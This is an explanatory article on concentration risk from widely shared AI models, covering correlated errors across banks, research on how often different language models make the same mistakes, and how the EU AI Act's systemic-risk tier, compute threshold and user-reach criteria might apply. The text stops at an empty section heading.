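# Regulation of concentration risk in widely used AI models

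## Outage, misuse and correlated error

In artificial intelligence, concentration risk is the danger that comes from many organisations relying on the same model, or on the same few suppliers of models and computing power. In banking, the term usually means too many loans to one borrower or industry. Some laws now treat reliance on the same AI models or suppliers, or the wide use that goes with it, as a source of risk in itself. The EU's AI Act has a stricter tier for some general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. It calls the models in this tier "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Financial regulators in the EU and UK can also directly oversee technology suppliers whose failure would hurt the financial system. The EU's powers come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, and the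 UK's from its critical third parties regime.

A widely used model can cause harm through an outage, through misuse, or by giving many people the same wrong answer while running normally. Rules designed for outages and misuse may not catch these shared errors, because nothing has visibly broken.

### How firms come to share a model

A bank that wants a large language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text to read and write it) rarely builds one. The cost and the shortage of skilled staff often leave a choice between a ready-made model and no generative AI at all, according to *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. A bank that buys a model relies on a chain of suppliers. A cloud host, such as Amazon Web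 Services or Microsoft Azure, rents out computing power. A model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, uses that power to train and run a model. A software vendor builds a product around the model, such as a tool that reads loan applications and returns a risk score. The deploying firm, here the bank, applies the product to its own customers. The Financial Stability Board also includes chip makers and the owners of training data in the chain, and it notes that some large technology companies now occupy several of these positions.

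A hundred banks can separately buy products from vendors, each for good reasons, and all end up relying on the same model, though no one chose this outcome. A bank may not know that it shares a model with the others, because its contract is with the vendor.

Surveys of financial firms give some idea of how concentrated the supply of AI has become. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's, so many firms evidently use more than one developer. The three largest cloud providers served over 80% of the industry. In Britain, the Bank of England's earlier *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that the top three suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, but only 44% of the model providers. *Third-party AI reaches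 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reported in November on a newer survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found outside suppliers' AI in just over half of the systems that matter most to firms. These figures all count suppliers or systems. None gives the number of lending decisions that rest on one version of one model, which would be more useful for judging the risk of shared mistakes.

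Supplier concentration and model concentration often occur together, but either can exist without the other. Two banks may buy from rival vendors that resell the same developer's model, so both banks' risk scores come from one source. Conversely, one cloud may host dozens of unrelated models. If the cloud fails, they all stop, but sharing a host does not cause them to make the same mistakes.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, can reduce the risk of a shared supplier outage without reducing the risk of correlated error. The Financial Stability Board counts them as a way to reduce dependence on particular providers, because a bank can run its own copy on its own machines. If 100 banks each run a private copy of the same model, no supplier can switch them all off, but every copy has the same blind spots.

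### Three kinds of failure

An outage is a failure that stops or badly degrades a model or service. Misuse is harm that someone deliberately uses a model to cause. A correlated error is the same or a similar mistake that a model makes for many users at once, while it is available and they are using it in good faith.

Engineers use an older term, common-cause failure, when several supposedly separate systems fail for one shared reason. The term covers outages as well as correlated errors. If a cloud region fails and 40 banks' chatbots go offline, that is a common-cause failure but not a correlated error, because no chatbot has given a wrong answer.

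Correlated error also differs from one firm's isolated mistake. If a bank feeds its scoring tool last year's income figures, or sets its approval threshold too low, the mistake is the bank's own, even if the tool runs on a widely used model. A rough test for correlated error is whether a second bank using the same model competently would have made the same error.

Herding by people is harder to distinguish from correlated model error, because both lead many institutions to err in the same direction. In the standard economic accounts of herding, which date from 1992, people copy what they see others do, sometimes against their own information, so herding stops when they can't see others' choices. Models can make the same errors without seeing each other's answers. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran four small open-weight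 models separately on true-or-false-style questions. Errors still had an average correlation of 0.68 between repeated runs of one model and 0.40 between different models. Much of this seems to come from training. In one family of models, the correlation between runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after the step that teaches a model to prefer the answers people rate highly. Banks that use AI models can therefore share an error without observing one another, and a rule against copying competitors would not prevent it.

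Some events fall into two categories. If an attacker tampers with a model's training data so that it misjudges everyone's loans, the event is both misuse and a correlated error. If a model's answers degenerate into gibberish, the event is better described as an outage than as an error.

The Financial Stability Board sorts these risks under different headings: dependence on outside suppliers, market correlations, cyber risks, and model risk and governance. Outages fit under the first and misuse mostly under cyber risks and fraud, but correlated error falls under both market correlations and model risk. Many of the authorities that answered the Board's 2025 survey ask firms about outside suppliers of AI, while few collect information on AI-related market correlations. A special feature in the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) addresses correlated error more directly.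 According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), firms that rely on the same AI technology can face a common risk even if one uses it to score loans and another to manage portfolios.

### One hundred banks

Suppose 100 banks each have a 5% chance per year of a serious fault in their loan scoring. If the faults are independent, the expected number of banks hit in a year is 100 × 0.05 = 5. In about 97 years out of 100, the number will be between one and nine. The chance of 20 or more in a given year is about one in ten million.

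If 100 banks each have an independent 5% chance of a model fault in a given year, the expected number with a fault is 5, and the chance of 20 or more is one in ten million. If all 100 use the same model and the fault lies in that model, the expected number is still 5, but either every bank has the fault or none does. All 100 have it in one year out of 20 on average, so the chance of 20 or more rises to one in twenty.

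The shared model also produces a misleading track record. With independent faults, at least one bank gets into trouble in 99.4% of years, so supervisors see failures regularly and can learn from them. With the shared model, there is a 60% chance of ten years without a fault, and such a run is no evidence that the eleventh year will go well for most banks.

Real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. The variance, which measures how widely the number of faulty banks spreads around its average, covers the whole range:

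Variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

Here n is the number of banks and p is each bank's chance of a fault. If a fault counts as 1 and no fault as 0, the variance for a single bank is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 in this example. Multiplying by n gives 4.75, the variance for 100 independent banks. The correlation between the faults of any two banks is r, which is 0 when a fault at one doesn't help predict a fault at the other, and 1 when they always fail together. The formula multiplies r by n − 1, here 99, because each bank has that many others it could fail with. The square bracket is the factor by which dependence increases the variance.

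The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, is easier to read because its unit is banks.

| Correlation r | Inflation factor 1 + 99r | Standard deviation (banks) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 5.3 |
| 0.21 | 21.8 | 10.2 |
| 0.56 | 56.4 | 16.4 |
| 1 | 100 | 21.8 |

Small correlations matter a lot when n is large. A correlation of 0.05 is too weak for any two banks to notice, but it multiplies the variance almost sixfold.

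The formula treats all banks as equal in size and uses one average correlation, which can describe either a system in which all banks occasionally fail together or one in which a smaller cluster often does. The value of p may also change, because a shared model might well be better than the 100 separate ones it replaces. If it cuts the yearly chance of a fault from 5% to 1%, the expected number of faulty banks falls from five to one, but there is still a 1% chance that all 100 fail. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether 100 failures at once are worse than 100 spread over many years. In lending they probably are, since a single bank's borrowers can go elsewhere and its losses are small relative to the system's capital.

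### How often different models make the same mistake

When banks use different models, the size of r has to be measured, and researchers have begun to measure something close to it. The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), uses the recorded answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to another 12,032. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In the first set, each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The models agreed 60% of the time. In the second set, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

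Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models made fewer errors, but those errors tended to overlap more, even after allowing for common origins.

In the data, a Google model and a model from the software company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. This does not prove that the models have a common origin, but it does show buyers that having different suppliers is weak evidence that two models are independent.

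Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a labour market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these rejections are not errors, since any sensible screen would reject applicants who are a poor fit.

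Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used newer models and a measure closer to the r in the formula. Each model acted as a judge that had to pick the better of two responses to a prompt, and the researchers compared its choices with trusted labels. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two styles of prompt each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. With n = 10 and r = 0.21, the square bracket equals 1 + 9 × 0.21, or about 2.9, so ten such judges provide roughly as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

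GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right on 91 to 93% of 400 items, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. At an error rate of about 8%, two independent judges would both be wrong on roughly one item in 150, while two judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.56 would both be wrong on about one in 20.

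Loan scoring produces a probability rather than a choice between two texts, so forecasting is a closer comparison. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The models erred on the same questions and in the same direction. Some of the answers may have been in the training data, so the exact figures are uncertain.

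Correlated errors don't necessarily show that models are too alike, because some questions are hard and even models with nothing in common will tend to fail on them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same kind of leaderboard data with a baseline that accounted for question difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But the paper estimated difficulty from the models' own answers. When it analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation vanished because questions that all of them failed were counted as hard. The correlation returned as the analysis included more varied models.

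Hossain and colleagues partly avoid this problem by estimating difficulty from the small open-weight judges and then comparing the frontier models with one another. The average correlation between frontier models stayed at about 0.47 on one dataset and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) also found more shared wrong answers than chance would produce, across 38 models and ten benchmarks, after allowing for how tempting each wrong answer was. Its baseline still uses each model's average error rate, so question difficulty could account for part of the excess.

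The dispute does not change the formula for the 100 banks, because r is the plain correlation, whatever produces it. A loan type that is hard for every model will hurt all the banks together, and so will a flaw the models inherited from common training data. The cause does matter for the remedy, since switching to a different model does not fix a problem that is hard for all of them. None of these studies tested loan scoring, so 0.21 and 0.56 are reasonable values to try in the formula, not estimates for banking.

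### Four test cases

The differences between the failures are easiest to see in particular cases. The four below are invented and simple enough to compare with the text of a law.

In the outage case, a widely used model is down for two days. Customer-service tools and some fraud checks stop working at hundreds of firms. The failure is obvious within minutes. Firms with a fallback use it, the others wait, and most of the harm ends when the service returns. The fault may lie with the developer or the cloud host, but this makes little difference to the affected firms.

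In the misuse case, an attacker breaks into a bank by using a model to write convincing messages to its staff and to search its software for weaknesses. The model stays available throughout and gives the attacker good answers. The bank need not be a customer of the model's developer. The number of firms that depend on the model has little effect on this risk, because one capable attacker is enough to cause the harm.

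In the lending case, a developer updates a model that 100 banks use for credit scoring, some directly and some through vendors, and the new version underrates the risk of lending to small companies that depend on a single large customer. The service keeps running and no one has attacked it. Each bank approves somewhat more of these loans, at interest rates that are slightly too low. A bank that compares itself with its competitors sees nothing odd, because they have all changed in the same way. The losses arrive at all 100 banks a year or two later, perhaps in a downturn. If the update had overrated the risk instead, all 100 banks would have refused the same sound companies. *Monoculture Robust Learning (2026)*, which studies how to train several models so that they do not all fail the same person, notes that applying to another lender offers far less protection when the lenders' errors are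 correlated.

In the advice case, a general-purpose assistant gives millions of people the same wrong guidance on health or voting. It might recommend an unsafe dose of a common painkiller, or tell voters that polling stations close an hour later than they do. No bank or other deploying firm stands between the model and the person who acts on its answer, so there is no risk department that might notice the error, and each user sees only one confident reply. Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, point out that some risks, such as those from a model's biases, become systemic through wide use, whether or not the model is at the technological frontier. An older model with a very large audience could do more damage this way than a far more capable one that few people use.

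## What "systemic risk" means in the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. The provider is the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. These duties cover correlated error only if the model is in the systemic-risk tier and the error itself counts as a systemic risk. For example, a model used by 100 banks can be in the tier because of the computing power used to train it, while its mistakes about loans fall outside the definition of systemic risk.

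The European Commission supervises these models through its AI Office. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the interpretation of the Act that it uses in enforcement, but only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The definition clause by clause

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be a risk that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning the chain of companies from the model's developer to its users.

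Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard is relative, and the European Commission expects it to rise as models improve. An unchanged model can therefore fall below the standard once newer models overtake it, though people may continue to use it.

The Act does not define "specific". On a strict reading, the word covers only risks that would not exist without frontier capabilities, such as a model guiding a novice through making a weapon when weaker models cannot. A looser reading also includes risks that are typical of advanced models even if lesser ones share them. Correlated error is hard to fit under the strict reading, because 100 banks using the same simple scorecard, without any AI, could also misjudge the same borrowers.

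The clause about impact is easier to satisfy because the impact can come from either the model's reach or its harms. Financial loss is not among the listed harms, so bad loans would qualify only if they harmed society as a whole or had a significant impact through the model's reach. The clause about propagation could describe either the risk or only the harms listed just before it. This ambiguity hardly matters for a shared model, because its errors pass from the developer through vendors to banks and their customers.

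Under the Act's definition, a model that runs normally and has well-meaning users can still create a systemic risk, provided the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.

### The compute presumption

A model enters the systemic-risk tier under Article 51(1)(a) if it has high-impact capabilities. Because such capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are additions and multiplications of decimal numbers. This threshold is 100 times the 10²³ operations above which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose.

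For most language models, a common estimate is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. With twice as much text, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies. The calculation does not include the number of people who use the model.

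*Recital 111* of the EU AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data in the total, as well as the main training run. But according to the European Commission's FAQ, a developer that trains a small model on text generated by a large one need not count the computing power used to train the large model. A small, cheap model can thus gain some of a large model's abilities, and possibly its blind spots, while staying under the threshold. Such models are attractive to firms that need to process millions of documents.

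The provider must estimate the model's total training compute before the main training run starts. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will. According to Recital 112, a provider can know this before training ends because companies reserve computing power in advance. The notification must include the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used to produce it.

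A provider can use the notification to argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks. Providers usually argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, citing actual or forecast benchmark results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the European Commission does not accept safety measures as grounds for an exemption, because a provider must still manage the risks it has reduced. The stricter duties apply while the Commission considers the case, and end if it informs the provider that it accepts the argument. An exempted provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

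### Designation by decision

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can also place a model in the tier by decision if it finds that the model has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to the standard in Article 51(1)(a). It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it.

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. Five concern the model and its training: the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power used, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its performance on tests, including its autonomy and access to tools. The other two are the number of registered end-users and the model's impact on the EU market due to its reach, which is presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to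 the model.

This presumption is much weaker than the one based on compute, which puts a model above 10²⁵ operations in the tier unless its provider successfully objects. A model with 10,000 business users meets one of seven criteria, to which the Annex assigns no weights, and the Commission must still consider the others before deciding whether the model belongs in the tier.

The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment six months or more after the decision, but it must give detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. The Commission can also designate a model above the compute threshold whose provider failed to notify it, and may fine the provider. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the threshold, not from the date of the decision.

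### Whether reach alone is enough

Lawyers can read these provisions in two ways. On the wide reading, the Commission may designate a model because many people use it, even if its capabilities are behind the frontier. On the narrow reading, reach only magnifies risks that come from frontier capabilities.

The argument for the wide reading runs as follows:

1. Under Article 51(1)(b), a model qualifies if it has equivalent "capabilities or an impact".
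2. The word "or" makes impact an alternative to capabilities.
3. Annex XIII treats reach as a source of impact.
4. The Commission can therefore designate a widely used model that lacks frontier capabilities.

The argument for the narrow reading begins with the definition:

1. Only a model that presents systemic risks belongs in the tier.
2. Under Article 3(65), systemic risks are specific to high-impact capabilities.
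3. Under Article 3(64), a model behind the frontier does not have such capabilities.
4. A model behind the frontier therefore cannot belong in the tier, however many people use it.

Supporters of the wide reading can cite Recital 111, under which a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". This is the Act's clearest statement of the wide reading, but it appears in a recital rather than an article. Recitals are numbered paragraphs, placed before the articles, that give EU lawmakers' reasons. They do not bind on their own, though courts use them to interpret the articles, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website. In the Nilsson case of 1998, the Court of Justice held that a preamble cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. If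 Article 3(65) clearly excludes reach as an independent ground, Recital 111 cannot restore it. The recital also supports the other side, since its reasoning starts from the premise that "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities".

The wide reading does not depend on the recital. Article 51(1)(b) is as binding as Article 3(65), and so is Annex XIII, because annexes are part of the law. The difficulty is that two binding provisions seem to support different readings.

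The first premise of the narrow argument is its weakest step, because Article 51(1) sets the conditions for entering the tier without requiring separate proof of a risk that fits the definition in Article 3(65). However, a designated provider can later ask the Commission to reconsider whether its model still presents systemic risks, which makes the definition relevant to whether the model stays in the tier.

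The second premise is the weakest part of the wide argument. The impact has to be "equivalent" to what Article 51(1)(a) sets out, but that provision mentions only capabilities, so it is unclear what the impact should be compared with. A supporter of the narrow reading could say that the comparison is with the impact of frontier capabilities, and that Annex XIII merely helps the Commission find advanced models that fall below the compute threshold. User numbers would then be indirect evidence of capability, since people tend to choose capable models. A supporter of the wide reading could answer that two impacts can be equal in size but have different causes.

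The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a legal analysis of a different question, but it describes how such disputes are usually resolved, by looking at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding provisions and the purpose of the law. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have a practical effect. *Effet utile* favours the wide reading, because the words "or an impact" have almost no effect on the narrow one. The Act's purpose also favours the wide reading, as the Act aims at a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Proportionality is a reason for caution. Paul Röttger and three co-authors, writing in the study of reach edited by Fernandez Llorca and colleagues, consider it legally feasible to take reach into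 account, but warn that a criterion based solely on reach could burden more providers and dilute the Act's focus on frontier risks.

Designating a model based on reach alone would also create a practical problem, because the provider would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, which by definition are specific to high-impact capabilities. If the model has no such capabilities, there may be nothing to assess. But Article 3(65) refers to the capabilities of "general-purpose AI models" in the plural, so the definition might describe a type of risk that advanced models have created as a class. A particular model could then also present that risk after falling somewhat behind. This reading is possible but not the most natural one.

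The European Commission's position is mixed. When it explains how to contest a classification, it takes the narrow view that a provider can show its model presents no systemic risks by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. But even after accepting this argument, the Commission reserves the right to designate the model later under Annex XIII. If a lack of frontier capabilities ruled out systemic risk, that right would matter only when the capabilities or the evidence about them had changed, and the duty to notify again already covers most such cases.

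The wide reading explains Article 51(1)(b) better because it gives every word a purpose, but it is harder to reconcile with the definition. The Commission could probably defend designating a popular model slightly behind the frontier, where evidence of capabilities and evidence of reach support each other. If it designated a weak model purely because many people use it, the provider would have a serious case in court.

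### The harms in Recital 110

Recital 110's examples of systemic risk include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The recital also lists particular concerns such as help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful bias, disinformation, and the risk that one event sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city, community or field of activity.

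Several of these could result from correlated error. False content, for example, can spread because a model is wrong as well as because someone wants to deceive. The recital also lists a model's reliability and fairness, alongside misuse and security, among the factors that influence systemic risk, which is some of the best evidence in the Act that lawmakers were not thinking only of attackers.

The term "bias" fits some errors better than others. The model in the lending case is biased in the statistical sense, because it consistently errs in favour of companies with a single large customer. But the recital pairs bias with discrimination, which suggests unfair treatment of people, and cheap loans to a certain type of company are not an obvious example of that.

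The phrase "chain reaction" also fits the lending case only in part. In a chain reaction, one failure causes the next, as when a bank's collapse brings down its lenders. In the lending case, 100 banks make the same mistake, but no bank's mistake causes another's. A chain reaction could follow if the losses led the banks to all cut lending at once and healthy companies failed as a result. The recital would then describe the consequences of a correlated error but not the error itself.

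Röttger and colleagues quote a sentence from the recital stating that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". This sentence fits both readings, because wider use raises the risk whether reach is a separate source of danger or only multiplies danger from other sources.

### The lending and advice cases

In the lending case, a developer's update makes a model underrate the risk of certain loans at 100 banks. The systemic-risk tier can apply only if that model is general-purpose. A system that can only score loans falls outside these rules, no matter how many banks use it. The European Commission applies the same logic to models that can only play chess or transcribe speech, even when their training used ten times the compute that normally marks a general-purpose model.

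If the banks use a frontier language model instead, it is almost certainly above the compute threshold, so it belongs in the tier however many banks use it. The update does not remove it from the tier either, because the Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same main training run as one model. The provider must also keep assessing the model's systemic risks throughout its life.

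The harder question is whether the mispriced loans are a systemic risk. Losses at 100 banks could well have a significant impact on the EU market, and they clearly spread through the value chain. One could argue that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, since those capabilities produce the concentration by leading 100 banks to entrust their lending decisions to one general model. But the faulty judgement is a lack of capability, and the simple scorecard shows that banks can share a lending error without a frontier model. This objection is stronger if "specific" is read strictly. If it is read loosely, the provider could reasonably have to assess the risk.

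In the advice case, an assistant gives millions of people the same wrong dose of a painkiller or the same wrong closing time for polling stations. These harms are easier to match to the Act's categories, since unsafe doses threaten public health, and false voting information affects a fundamental right and the democratic processes mentioned in Recital 110. The value chain is short if the assistant's developer delivers the answer directly to the user, but the Act sets no minimum length.

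The phrase "specific to high-impact capabilities" is again the obstacle, perhaps an even greater one, because a more capable model would probably get the dose wrong less often. One could reply that better models also attract more users and more trust, so their rarer mistakes do more harm. Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models share more of their errors supports this reply a little, because it suggests that asking a second advanced model may not expose the mistake.

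The dispute about reach also matters most in the advice case. If the assistant runs on a model below the compute threshold, only a Commission decision can bring that model into the tier. Röttger and colleagues describe this kind of situation, in which widely used assistants mislead people in ordinary use. They think that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe but that its milder harms are almost certainly happening already. Their study does not cover models deployed in critical settings such as finance, so it is less useful for the lending case.

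### The position in December 2026

The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission accepts that a new release may still qualify for the later deadline, because later versions from the same training run count as the same model.

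The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026). Its official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), leaves Articles 3(64), 3(65), 51 and 52 and Annex XIII unchanged, so the dispute over reach remains.

The Omnibus does change who supervises products built on these models. The AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising most AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as the underlying general-purpose model. This would normally include the assistant in the advice case. Certain systems provided by financial institutions are exempt, so the change has little effect on the lending case. Lawmakers also postponed the Act's separate requirements for high-risk AI systems in sensitive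 areas until December 2027. Those requirements cover tools that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, but not companies.

The compute threshold is still 10²⁵. Under the Omnibus, the Commission can still change it through a delegated act. Such an act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. The Commission does not appear to have done so thus far.

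The European Commission also does not appear to have designated any model under Article 51(1)(b), for its reach or on any other ground. Article 52(6), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in its online edition of the Act, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. No official list seems to be public yet, and reports of designations on unofficial websites are not a reliable substitute. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which reflects its large audience, as announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. That designation falls under a separate law on online platforms and does not affect whether the models behind ChatGPT are in the AI Act's tier.

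## Counting users to measure a model's reach

To designate a model partly for its large number of users, the Commission would need a way to count them. Two of the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act concern use. Point (f) is the model's reach, which is presumed to have high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Point (g) is the number of registered end-users, for which the Annex sets no threshold.

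Both criteria are imprecise. Point (f) counts businesses to which the provider has "made available" the model, so it measures access rather than use. If a cloud company lists a model in a catalogue open to 50,000 business customers and only 200 ever try it, the model still meets the threshold on a literal reading. Conversely, if a vendor builds a model into a product for 500 banks, the vendor may be the only one of these companies registered with the model's developer. A firm with 100,000 employees and a shop with one employee each count as a single business user. Point (g) excludes everyone who uses a chatbot without an account.

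### Where the 10,000 figure comes from

The same threshold of 10,000 business users appears in the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), a fair-competition law for very large platforms, or "gatekeepers". The EU presumes that a platform is an important gateway between businesses and consumers if it had at least 45 million monthly end-users and 10,000 active business users in the EU in the last financial year. A gatekeeper must also have a very high turnover or market value. The AI Act's test is looser because businesses need only have access to the model, and the presumption requires no minimum number of end-users.

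The AI Act's drafting history shows how the figure ended up in an annex. In autumn 2023, negotiators were considering a separate tier for general-purpose AI systems "at scale". Google (2023), in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, urged them to reject it, calling the number of users a poor and unstable measure of risk. Under a draft of 28 November, attached to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), 10,000 registered business users would still have been enough on their own to place a model in the systemic-risk tier, unless its provider successfully objected. The same rule applied to models above the compute threshold, which was then 10²⁶ operations.

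The revised *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, no longer included the independent route. The drafters had also moved the 10,000 presumption to an annex, added registered end-users to the list and lowered the compute threshold to 10²⁵. The dispute over whether reach is enough stems from the words "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b). These words are probably left over from the November draft, where they referred back to the deleted route.

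Neither draft mentions the Digital Markets Act in its provisions on general-purpose models. In *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, Kutterer (2024) writes that the political deal drew on elements of that law, and compares a provider's right to contest its classification with the similar right of gatekeepers. Kutterer mentions the 10,000 figure but does not give its origin. The matching number and similar wording make it likely that the negotiators borrowed the figure, though the drafts do not prove it. If they did, the figure was chosen for a law about businesses that depend on a platform to reach their customers, not to address shared errors.

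### A proposal for monthly user counts

Paul Röttger, Dirk Hovy, Debora Nozza and Joaquin Vanschoren set out a detailed plan for measuring reach in a study they wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The study, edited by Fernandez Llorca and colleagues, presents the writers' own opinion, not the Commission's position. The Joint Research Centre (2025) expects it and five other studies on general-purpose models to inform policy, but the Commission does not appear to have adopted the plan.

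Röttger and colleagues define a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly, by giving it inputs and getting responses. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and employees who upload documents for analysis. The definition leaves out indirect exposure, such as reading an article written by AI or receiving an automated decision, because almost every internet user has some contact with the output of the major models, and counting it would make the measure useless for telling one model from another.

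Under the plan, a person counts as a user of a model after sending it more than N requests within a period T. The authors suggest a month for T. They leave N open, but want it to be above one, so that people who try a model once do not count, and low enough to include casual users. The method of counting depends on how people get access:

- On a website or app that requires an account, the company running it counts registered users.
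- Where no account is necessary, it counts internet (IP) addresses. This is less accurate, since one person may use several addresses.
- Where software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), the company offering the API counts its customers.

For APIs, the plan favors counting customers over counting access keys or requests. One customer can create many access keys, which are not tied to a particular model, and can send millions of requests. But a customer may also be a company whose app has a million users, so the plan makes that company report its users too. This partly answers another of Google's objections, that it is unclear how to count the users of a model that many other companies have built into their products.

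The duty to report would fall on whoever makes a model available for people to use, including cloud companies, app makers and firms that run a model for their own staff. This group is much broader than the AI Act's definition of a provider, and the proposal leaves open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports. Each company would send the authority a simple spreadsheet every month, with one line per model, and the authority would add up the figures for each model.

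The plan has two thresholds. The first determines which companies must report, based on how many people use any of the general-purpose models a company offers. Under the plan, this threshold would probably be in the thousands of users, which is expected to bring in hundreds of companies. The plan rejects revenue and staff numbers as a basis because a small company can have many users. The second threshold determines when a model's reach becomes relevant to whether it poses systemic risk. It applies to the model's total users across all companies, and the plan suggests setting it in the millions.

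Neither number is final, because nobody knows how many users most models have. The authors expect a few companies and models to account for most use, and many small ones to share the rest. They propose that companies start reporting several months before the authority fixes the thresholds. It could then set the first threshold to cover, say, 90% of all use.

Adding up reports from different companies counts some people twice, because they use a model through two companies' products or through one company's app and its API. A company that builds an app on an API is also counted as a user, in addition to the app's own users. Röttger and colleagues expect the overall effect to be negligible. This is clearly true of app makers, since each adds only one to a total that may be in the millions, but it is less clear for people who use several products. If 4 million people use a model and a quarter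 of them also use it through a second company, the reported total is 5 million, which is 25% too high. An error of that size could put a model over the threshold, and the authority could not correct it from monthly totals, because they do not identify individual users.

The paper rejects public data such as downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, web searches, news coverage and academic citations, because these measure popularity rather than use. They cannot show how many people in the EU used a model last month, or when the number fell below a threshold. Some do not exist for closed models, and others are easy to manipulate.

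It is hard to count a model's users with surveys because few people know which model, let alone which version, produced an answer, even if they know that they used ChatGPT. The authority would also have to survey large samples every month, which would be expensive.

Even companies that know which version they are running would need a rule for grouping versions. If each update counts as a separate model, a developer that releases one every few weeks could have several models with 2 million users each and none with 10 million. The Commission treats versions from the same main training run as one model, which would avoid this problem if the same rule were used in the reports.

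### How small biases add up

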